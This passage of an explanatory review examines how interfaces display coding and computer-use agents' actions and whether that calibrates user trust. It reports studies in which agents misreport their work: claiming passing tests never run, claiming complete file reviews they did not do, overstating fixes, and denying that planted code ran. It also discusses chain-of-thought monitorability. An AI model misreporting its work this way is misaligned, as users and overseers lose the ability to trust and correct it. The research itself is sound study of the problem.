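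It would help less with requirements the user has not stated. The programmers had a written brief to compare with the code, but someone who asks an agent to "get this Python project running" has not told it to leave the shell settings alone. A display can show that the agent changed them, but the user has to decide whether that was part of the job.

Even trained readers who can see the whole run can disagree about what counts as an error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how errors develop in long agent runs, three annotators examined each of 50 failed runs, which had 1,373 steps in total. The annotators had practised on other runs and had to give specific evidence for each step they marked as wrong, but they still agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.538). They unanimously marked 381 steps as errors.

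These annotators worked only on runs that had failed. A person reading the trace of a project that now works has less reason to suspect any of the steps, and has no second or third reader to compare findings with.

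## Whether the displayed record matches what the agent did

Careful reading does not protect users from false information in a display. Most traceability interfaces combine the action log, the agent's stated plan or reasoning, and its self-report. The agent writes all of these except the log.

Logged actions, the agent's explanations and its unverified claims can look alike on the screen. Suppose a timeline for the Python project has the entries "edited .bashrc", "needed to make the program available" and "confirmed that the project runs". The first could come straight from the log, the second is the agent's explanation, and the third might be the agent's claim with no other evidence to support it. If the interface shows all three in the same way, the user can't tell which one the software recorded.

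### How much of the log a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three sources in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as running commands, reading and writing.

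Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) ÷ (all logged actions)

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. An agent with a log of that length might report that it changed the login page, added a test, updated the documentation and fixed the bug. The first three claims would each match an edit in the log, but the fourth describes an outcome and matches no single action. The report would therefore omit 56 of the 59 actions, or 94.9%, which is also the median in the study. The mean was 90.6%.

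The second measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers). Suppose the 59 actions were 30 reads, 14 edits and 15 commands, and the model listed three edits and one command. Its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be only 4/59, or 6.8%:

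F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.068 ÷ (1 + 0.068) ≈ 0.13

The average score was 0.20, so the model recovered about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to get the types of action right.

Both results are low partly because of how the measures work. Each claim could match only one action, so "updated all the tests" would count as one edit even if the agent had made ten. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, such as opening a file before editing it. A developer reading the same report would assume these routine steps and usually be right, but few people would guess an unusual step, such as an edit to .bashrc.

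Users also can't treat an incomplete report as a sign of a problem, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what an agent planned instead of what it did. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then reads another file and stops. The log contains two of the three planned steps in the right order, so the divergence between plan and log is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

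The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log. The researchers' "repair" index subtracts one share from the other:

repair = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share found in the log) = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median score across the 2,327 sessions with all three records was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more closely. But scores tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), from negative when agents followed their plans exactly to positive when they departed from them most.

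Some of this correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated, because both use the same plan and log. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but this adjustment does not rule out every such effect. The measures also compare only types of action, so a report can match the plan's sequence while describing different edits. The researchers do not conclude that agents intend to mislead.

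The drift would still be a problem for an interface that shows the plan beside the report. A user might take a match between the two as confirmation, even though the same agent wrote both.

### Claims of success without evidence

One of the study's measures, the number of claims the log supported, failed its validation check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge the claims that fixed rules could not settle, then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model classified 66 as supported, but they classified only 36 that way. Their verdicts matched the model's on 55 claims, for a kappa of 0.185, not far above chance. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model classified the claim as supported and they did not.

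The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's figure for the overall share of unsupported claims. They still use the omission figure, because a lenient model would only make reports look more complete than they are.

The hand check found some clear examples. One agent reported, "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions, none of which ran the tests. The only commands were text searches through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the project's online copy, but its log included a check of what had changed and no push command.

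Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a better estimate of how common such claims are. They checked 435 reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, against the records. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning that the records contradicted it or the agent claimed more than the records established. Some of these claims may still have been true.

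They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent changed how a program set up its database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because each block of setup instructions began with a comment and the setup code was discarding every block that did. The log would have shown that the agent made the edit, but not whether the edit worked.

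Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at problems that developers had noticed themselves. In 20,574 coding sessions, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. In one session, a developer asked for a full check of a feature, and the agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

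Misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems became less frequent overall. But the growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. Command-line sessions had more misreporting and became more common in the later months, which may explain some of the trend. The study also could not count false reports that developers believed.

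These three studies overlap because they all use sessions from SWE-chat. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from a controlled test. The researchers asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

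| Outcome | Runs, of 1,140 |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 (32%) |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 (13%) |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 (19%) |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) |

The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered every file. A user would have had good reason to want to know which files they had not covered, and the log contained enough information to identify them.

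### Errors in automatic labels

An interface can add its own labels to the log, such as "verified" for a step, instead of relying on the agent's account. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested how well such labels describe a run. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result about 15% of the time. A simple rule then labelled a run "verified" if the agent had repeated an earlier calculation.

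One of the researchers reviewed 81 runs and agreed with the rule on 67 of them (83%). Most runs contained no real checking, so agreement could be high simply because the rule left off the "verified" label. The reported figures imply that the rule labelled 16 runs as verified and that the reviewer agreed with only four of those labels. Some of the other 12 came from agents stuck in a loop, repeating the same calculation without checking anything.

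The reviewer did not choose the runs at random and probably included more difficult ones than usual. But two other people who labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels also agreed only weakly with each other (kappa = 0.29), partly because people have different ideas of what counts as verification.

The label can also be missing when an agent has corrected an error. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the problem, and its final answer was right. A display that showed only the label would hide both the faulty calculator and the agent's correction. Depending on the model, agents silently replaced the wrong value in 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell what had happened to it.

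The rule's label for whether the final answer was correct matched the reviewer's every time. Labels are therefore more reliable when software can compare a result with a known answer than when it has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

### Whether displayed reasoning gives the real reason

Users also want to know why an agent did something, but the log rarely includes the reason. Many interfaces therefore show the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. That text is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

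*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers test this. They can change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes as expected. Or they can add a cue to the question, such as a hint that the user prefers one answer, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, but the reasoning text never mentions the cue, the text has left out something that influenced the answer.

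One objection to the second test is that the text may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model had limited room to write. The difference matters less to a user than to someone studying the model, because the user does not see the real reason in either case. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that the result can also depend on where and how researchers deliver the cue.

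The displayed text can differ from the real process in several ways. A model may reach an answer and then write a justification for it, or the text may help it compute an answer without describing how. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so interface designers have little evidence of faithfulness to use when they choose a model.

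The latest evidence suggests that displayed reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) was more reassuring, because a model that cannot easily control its reasoning text will have more difficulty hiding something in it. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that stronger pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing the steps down, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

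*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

This work mainly concerns monitoring for safety, and users of ordinary interfaces may see even less of the reasoning than a monitor does. In SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contained separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests the tools had saved summaries. An explanation such as "needed to make the program available" may be a useful lead, but the user should check it against the error message or web page that came before the action.

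### Trust that matches the wrong record

Suppose an agent completes 100 jobs and reports passing tests in all of them, but it ran the tests successfully in only 70. A user who reads every report carefully would expect the agent to be right about its tests every time. That trust would match the reports but be 30 percentage points too high. Rereading the reports would not help, because they don't show that 30 of the claims are false.

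False reports also make it harder to compare agents. If two agents each skip three files in a review, and one admits it while the other claims to have read everything, the first looks less thorough even though both did the same work. A user could understand both reports correctly and still wrongly conclude that the second agent is better. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, though here it results from the false record.

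Peng and Li avoided this problem by writing the events in their test scenarios themselves, so their results show how people judge an agent from a record the researchers controlled. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, by contrast, the display could repeat the agent's false claims.

### Linking claims to the actions that verify them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the self-report as one record among three and linking its claims to the log, as LEDGER does. They distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. The interface can link a claim such as "I edited the settings file" to the edit itself. It needs to link a claim such as "all tests pass" to the action that checked the result, and it should mark the claim if no such action exists.

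The link also has to point to evidence about the right version of the work. If an agent runs the tests and then edits the code, the test run does not show that the final code passes.

| Claim | Evidence to link | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I edited the settings file" | The edit | The new setting may not work |
| "All tests pass" | A successful test run after the last edit | The tests may not cover what the user needs |
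| "I reviewed every file" | Output containing text from each file | The agent may have read only part of a file |
| "I did not change .bashrc" | No logged edit to .bashrc | Another program may have changed it |

Software can make some of these links with fixed rules, such as looking for a command that runs tests, but other claims require interpretation. Yang and colleagues' tool, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the records and return the relevant evidence. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

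This is much better than the failed check in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, perhaps because FaithDetector used a newer model and more specific instructions. But the reports came from the same collection of sessions that the researchers had used to develop those instructions, so FaithDetector may do worse on reports from other collections. No one has shown that its output improves users' judgement either.

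Checking claims also misses actions the agent never mentioned, such as the edit to .bashrc, so the interface needs to check the log for important actions that no claim covers and show those too.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest showing planned steps that the agent never carried out and actions that it never planned. The list of unplanned actions could be very long. In their data, 87% of executed actions had no counterpart in a stated plan, mostly because plans were much shorter than logs. An interface would have to filter this list, perhaps by showing only lasting changes or actions outside the project folder.

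### What the log leaves out

Even an accurate log may record only the command the agent ran, not everything the command did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where an ordinary command could load a planted file in place of a trusted software module. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In some reports, they falsely denied that the code had run.

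Comparing the computer before and after the task also would not always have shown that the planted code ran, because some agents deleted or overwrote the marker file it left. The researchers could tell what had happened because they had also kept an independent history of file changes. A list of persistent changes, like the one in AgentTrace, would leave out a file that was created and deleted during the run.

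Some actions may be missing from the log. When Tang and colleagues first used a language model to find problems in coding sessions, they discarded 13,778 of its 29,896 findings. Of those discarded, 36% were findings that an agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the chat log. An interface that marks "no test run found" could be wrong in the same way if the tests ran somewhere it does not record.

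The displayed record can also omit the work of subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Smyth and colleagues found that coding tools store subagent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect the separate records before they could tell which files an agent had covered. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work to subagents in 61 of its 100 runs. Without the subagents' records, an interface could show a file as unopened when a subagent had read it.

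The log can also accurately record wrong information. In a second experiment, Adeniji and colleagues had agents look up the energies of molecules in a database that sometimes returned the wrong value. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and they repeated only 2 of the 718 faulty lookups. A claim about one of these energies would link to a real lookup showing the same number, so the user would need a second source to find the error.

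## Whether users' trust comes to match the agent's reliability

A complete and truthful record may not make users' trust match the agent's reliability. A user might read an accurate account of the .bashrc edit and trust the agent exactly as much as before. Another might trust every agent more because the account looks professional. To test for calibration, researchers need agents, or runs of one agent, that differ in reliability. They also need to know which runs were good, to check whether people trust or accept those runs more than the others. If every run in a study is equally flawed, researchers can tell whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it followed reliability.

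### Measuring attitude and behaviour

Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, each needs its own measure. For attitude, researchers can ask people how often they expect an agent to succeed, then compare the answer with how often it does:

trust gap = expected success rate − actual success rate

Subtracting the agent's actual success rate from the rate users estimate gives a positive gap when users overtrust the agent and a negative gap when they distrust it. Researchers have to ask users for a rate because a score of 5 on a seven-point trust scale has no obvious equivalent success rate.

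For behaviour, researchers can compare how often people accept right and wrong work:

acceptance difference = (right work accepted ÷ all right work) − (wrong work accepted ÷ all wrong work)

Someone who accepts all the right work and rejects all the wrong work scores 100 points, while someone who accepts right and wrong work equally often scores zero. If rejecting work counts as flagging it, the score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

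"Right" has to mean acceptable to the user as well as successful, and researchers need to settle borderline cases before the study begins.

### An example with two agents

Suppose Agent A completes 90% of its jobs acceptably and Agent B completes 60%. People who see only a chat summary can't tell the agents apart and expect each to succeed 70% of the time. Two other interfaces, a polished timeline and a view that highlights evidence, change these expectations in different ways.

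| Display | Expected success of A (actual: 90%) | Expected success of B (actual: 60%) | Average size of the trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summary | 70% | 70% | 15 points |
| Polished timeline | 85% | 85% | 15 points |
| Evidence view | 88% | 62% | 2 points |

The timeline raises trust in both agents by 15 points. This brings trust in A closer to A's actual reliability but moves trust in B further from B's, so the average gap stays the same. Only the evidence view calibrates trust, because it raises trust in A and lowers it in B. Average trust rises from 70% to 85% with the timeline and to 75% with the evidence view, so a researcher who reported only this average might wrongly recommend the timeline.

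However, a small trust gap doesn't guarantee good decisions about individual jobs. Suppose two people each review 100 jobs by Agent B, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong, and each accepts 62. The first chooses at random and accepts about 37 right jobs and 25 wrong ones. The second accepts 54 right jobs and 8 wrong ones. Both might say they expect B to succeed about 62% of the time, but the acceptance difference is about zero for the first person and 70 points for the second. A trace is most useful for calibrating trust in individual jobs, since people could learn an agent's overall success rate from a single number.

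### What AgentTrace's trust score measured

Participants in Peng and Li's study rated their own "calibrated trust judgment" after using each interface, and the score rose from 3.3 to 5.2 out of 7 with AgentTrace. This self-rating is not a trust gap or an acceptance difference, and it doesn't measure whether participants trusted one run more than another.

Peng and Li do not quote the statement that participants rated, and participants could have read it in two ways. If they rated their trust in the agent, the increase is puzzling, because they had just found more of its risky actions. If they rated their ability to decide when to trust it, the score is closer to a measure of confidence. Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy in other studies, where people were often sure of wrong answers they had accepted and of code whose defects they had missed.

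The choice of runs is a bigger problem. The agent did something risky in all three, so even a perfect measure of trust could not have shown whether participants trusted the agent more when it worked carefully.

Peng and Li's defence relies on participants' comments that AgentTrace helped them see when the agent had done something it shouldn't have. These comments are some evidence against the worst possibility, that the interface makes people comfortable with whatever the agent does. But they can't show that participants would have trusted a clean run more or rejected the risky ones.

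Peng and Li could test this by pairing each risky run with a clean run of the same task. In the clean run of the Python task, the agent would install its packages inside the project folder and leave .bashrc alone. Suppose that with the summary, people accepted 80% of the clean runs and 70% of the risky ones. If they accepted 80% and 30% with AgentTrace, the gap would have grown from 10 to 50 points. If they accepted 40% and 30%, the gap would still be 10 points, and AgentTrace would only have made them more suspicious.

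### Trust in true and fabricated text

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written text, included the comparison that AgentTrace's evaluation lacked. In the study, 81 people rated short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, while others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China or a molecule called "Theanine-B".

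Each person read one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a sidebar that showed how many claims were verified and listed sources. For a true summary, the sidebar might show five out of five claims verified.

| Display | Average rating of fabricated text | Average rating of true text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
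| Sidebar of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a label, people could not reliably tell true text from false. With the sidebar, they rated the true text much higher than the false text, because ratings of the true text rose and ratings of the false text fell. Calibration requires both changes, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both ratings.

The size of the effect is less certain. Each participant saw the sidebar only once, beside either a true summary or a fabricated one, so the 4.15-point difference compares different people. It also compares different topics, because the fabricated text with a sidebar was always about matcha, while the true texts with a sidebar were about silk or quantum computing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend repeating the experiment with every combination. The same problem affects the other rows. Differences in topic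 may explain why people rated true text higher with the banner than without a label, even though the paper describes the banner as a crude penalty.

The sidebar was also always right, because the researchers set it by hand to test whether people would use a correct signal. They describe the result as an upper limit on what the display could achieve.

They tested a real scoring system separately. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives more weight to reputable sources that closely match the claim. It also has the AI answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other.

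Among 200 answers, 41 of which another AI judged false, a randomly chosen true answer had about a 54% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one, compared with 50% for random scoring. The search for evidence alone did no better than chance, partly because the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people follow the sidebar and ignore the text, rating everything marked as verified at 8.08 and everything else at 3.93. Then

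rating difference = 4.15 × (share of true texts marked verified − share of false texts marked verified).

If the system marked 60% of true texts and 40% of false ones as verified, the difference would shrink from 4.15 points to 0.83. People would trust the sidebar as much as before, even though its marks would be less accurate. The same would apply to an agent interface that marked claims in a self-report as supported by the log.

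### Plausible plans and easy answers

*Plan-Then-Execute* measured calibration with an actual agent. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. After each stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Their answer counted as calibrated if they trusted a good plan or result, or distrusted a flawed one:

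calibrated trust = share of answers that are "yes" for right work or "no" for wrong work

This score depends on the mix of good and flawed work. Someone who trusted everything from Agent A would score 90% without checking anything. The researchers limited this problem by choosing three tasks where the agent's initial plan was good and three where it was flawed, so a person who trusted all six plans would score 50%.

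The hypothesis was that people who were more involved would become more critical, and that their trust would therefore be better calibrated. Involvement did help people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes as the agent worked, which improved the results, but it did not calibrate their trust. It also took more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and sometimes led them to make a good plan worse.

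The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people. A plan could read well and cover everything the user had asked for but still be flawed, because the agent turned each main step into a single action. If a step described two actions, the agent might carry out only one. A person had to remember this limitation to distrust the plan.

Editing may also have made calibration harder to measure, because people who changed a plan were judging something they had partly written and may have trusted it for that reason. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its mistakes may differ from those of current agents. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that traceability interfaces calibrate trust. Participants who edited plans and approved actions were more involved than someone who reads a trace afterwards, yet their trust did not follow the quality of the work.

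*ReTrace* also set out to test whether a better display of an AI's written reasoning would calibrate users' trust in it. Each of the 18 participants reviewed the reasoning behind answers to an arithmetic problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle. They saw the reasoning for one answer as raw text, for another as nested blocks and for the third as a timeline.

The blocks and the timeline helped people understand the reasoning. For example, people using the raw text misjudged how much of it the AI had spent checking its work by a median of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for either visual display. (Both displays showed the figure.)

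But almost everyone judged the answers correctly even with the raw text, which the researchers attribute to the questions being easy. In the arithmetic problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to check the total. Most people can do this without reading the AI's reasoning.

Participants' comments suggest that the displays made some people more doubtful, because they saw the AI repeatedly check itself, and others more confident, because they could follow what it had done. Either reaction might be reasonable, but a study would need harder questions and enough wrong answers to show which one improves people's judgement.

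### How much explanation people need

Research on this problem predates language-model agents. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army experiments on complacency, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around possible hazards, and participants had to accept or reject each suggestion.

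RoboLeader was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants could catch a bad suggestion by reading the commander's messages. For example, if the map showed a hazard ahead but the commander had reported that it was gone, the convoy should stay on its original route.

The first experiment had 60 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestions, the second also saw the reason for each suggestion, and the third saw the reason and the age of the information in hours. Each person received 12 good suggestions and 6 bad ones across three missions. The acceptance differences below come from the reported averages.

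| What RoboLeader showed | Bad suggestions accepted, of 6 | Good suggestions rejected, of 12 | Acceptance difference | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 39 points | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 72 points | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 50 points | 61.6 |

Giving a reason cut the number of bad suggestions people accepted by almost two-thirds and hardly changed how many good ones they rejected. People had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Also showing the information's age undid much of this improvement.

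The group that saw the most information did not report a significantly higher workload, although Wright and colleagues had expected too much explanation to overload people. Their main explanation is that the extra detail was ambiguous. A participant might learn that a report was four hours old without knowing whether a hazard was likely to last that long. The times in an agent's log could cause similar uncertainty. A user may see that the agent checked a price yesterday but not know how often the price changes.

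It is less clear that complacency caused the errors. The researchers treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but the group that saw only the reason accepted the fewest bad suggestions and also accepted them fastest, in about 6 seconds compared with 8 for the other groups.

Stated trust was a misleading guide to these results. The group that made the best decisions had the lowest average trust score, though the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that saw the most information. The three groups' averages were 65%, 59% and 69% of the way up the trust scale, all close to RoboLeader's actual success rate. Mistaking these percentages for the success rates participants expected would make every group seem well calibrated, including the one that accepted more than half of the bad suggestions.

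In the second experiment, participants also received information about possible hazards on the suggested detour. The reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. When participants were also told how old the information was, they performed worse and decided faster, so this again seemed to encourage complacency. More explanation can therefore reduce or restore complacency, depending on whether it helps people check the advice and on what they already know. An agent's stated reason may be very useful to someone who has only a chat summary but add little for someone who can already see which files changed.

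### Showing users an agent's measured reliability

An interface could also show users how confident an agent says it is in its own work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such statements can be trusted. The researchers ran agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

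They checked whether these ratings were calibrated and whether they discriminated between successes and failures. Ratings are calibrated if they match the agent's success rate, so that, for example, the agent succeeds in 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Ratings discriminate if they tend to be higher for successes than for failures. An agent that reports 75% confidence every time and succeeds in 75% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a user decide which results to check.

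Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell successful tasks from failed ones, generally improved in customer service but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So even an agent whose confidence matches its overall success rate may be unable to tell users which tasks it got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues want developers to report detailed measurements of reliability alongside accuracy, and they list interface design as one area where their measures could guide research. A traceability interface could show an agent's measured success rate on similar jobs in place of its stated confidence. If Agent B reported 95% confidence in all its work, users would see its 60% success rate instead. This could close the trust gap without users having to read a trace.

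It would do less for the acceptance difference, because a single success rate is the same for good and bad runs. How much it helps with individual jobs also depends on how consistent the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues repeat each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks,

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose Agent B always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Then *p* is always 1 or 0, and its consistency is 1. Users could learn from its record which kinds of job to give it. If it instead succeeds on 60% of attempts at every task, its consistency is only (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Its record can't tell users which attempts will fail, so they need to inspect each result. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models they tested.

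A measured success rate also may not apply to a particular user's work. Many of the agents performed differently when the researchers reworded the same request, so a rate from a standard test could be too high or too low for someone who phrases tasks unusually. The interface would need to show which tasks the rate came from and how many times the agent had attempted them.

Older experiments suggest that information about reliability can change users' trust but may not change their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. Participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. In Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 experiment, by contrast, users' confidence became better calibrated but their behaviour barely changed.

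A trial with computer-use agents would need to measure both the trust gap and the acceptance difference. Researchers could give three groups of people jobs done by Agents A and B. The first group would see the agents' stated confidence, the second their measured success rates, and the third those rates with a trace. The success rates should mainly reduce the trust gap. If the trace also helps people judge individual jobs, the third group should have a larger acceptance difference than the second.

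## What scenario studies can and cannot show about everyday use

Most of the evidence on traceability interfaces comes from scenario-based evaluations, in which people inspect prepared runs of an agent that did not act for them. Peng and Li wrote the events in their runs, so they knew the edit to .bashrc was there to find. In ordinary use, if a developer works with an agent for a week and reports no problems, a researcher can't tell whether there were none or the developer missed them. Using prepared runs also meant that everyone saw the same edit, so neither display had an easier set of anomalies, and that no participant was left with an open port on their own computer.

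Scenario studies need tasks with known answers, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took theirs from AssistantBench, a public set of web research questions, and for their later studies kept only those with a right or wrong answer. Even some of these answers depend on unstated choices. For a question about shipping prices, the benchmark answer assumes that the parcel is not going to a home address, because a home address would mean ticking another box. The "correct" answer would therefore be wrong for someone sending a birthday present to a friend's home.

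### Looking because someone asked

Peng and Li told participants at the start to work out what had happened, what might be risky and what might need fixing. After each run, they asked participants about things like changed configuration files and open ports, so by the second run participants knew what kinds of change to watch for. Someone who comes back to a working Python project in everyday use has not been prompted to look for these things.

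Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment without a scenario. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

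AgentTrace's participants found 76% of the planted actions with the trace, and still found 42% with the summary and log. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because a permission prompt interrupts someone doing something else, while a trace shows a finished run to someone with time to read it. But the commands in Anthropic's test were meant to be obvious, unlike a planted edit to .bashrc. AgentTrace's participants knew there was something to look for, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

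Anthropic's testers may also have been more careless than usual, since they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. And the company published the result to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. This gives some support for having software do the first round of checking, although it provides little evidence of how well people would review a short list of doubtful actions.

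### When anomalies are rare

All three AgentTrace runs contained planted anomalies, and half the answers in the final Magentic-UI study were wrong. Agents presumably need correcting less often in everyday use, but there is no good estimate of how much less. Anthropic examined manually approved sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of them. The share among all sessions is probably much lower.

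The table shows why this matters, using a hypothetical reviewer who checks 1,000 runs and flags 76% of those with an anomaly and 10% of those without one. The 76% comes from AgentTrace, which counted actions instead of runs, and the 10% is invented.

| Share of runs with an anomaly | Real anomalies flagged | Sound runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 50 | 88% |
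| 10% | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| 2% | 15 | 98 | 13% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but when only 2% of runs contain an anomaly, they have to investigate seven or eight flagged runs for each real anomaly.

Peng and Li scored only the planted actions that participants identified, so the false alarm rates in the example below are invented. Without measured rates, it is hard to know how useful the extra detections would be. If 2% of 1,000 runs were anomalous, and a person using the summary and log flagged 42% of the anomalous runs and 5% of the sound ones, they would raise about 8 real flags and 49 false ones, so 15% of the flags would be real. If AgentTrace raised the two rates to 76% and 10%, the person would catch about 7 more anomalies and raise 49 more false alarms, and the share of real flags would fall to 13%.

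People may also become less alert when anomalies are rare. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, and those who had already seen dozens of harmless prompts before it did worst. Nobody has run the equivalent test with traces, in which a person reads fifty normal traces before one with an anomaly.

### Reading about someone else's computer

A participant in a scenario study doesn't know what was in the .bashrc file before the agent edited it, or whether another project needs an older version of a package. The computer's owner might know both, and might see at once that a change would cause trouble. The owner also knows what they wanted but didn't tell the agent. In the final Magentic-UI study, three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them if the task had been their own. In this respect, people may be better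 at spotting problems in their own runs than in prepared ones.

But owners also want the project to work and have other things to do. One participant in the same study admitted that they could switch their brain off when using such systems, and another expected to check only some of the listed requirements. Studies that use prepared runs may therefore underestimate how much people know and overestimate how carefully they look. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and a display that helps an attentive participant who is new to the project may not help a distracted owner.

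### Displays that researchers made by hand

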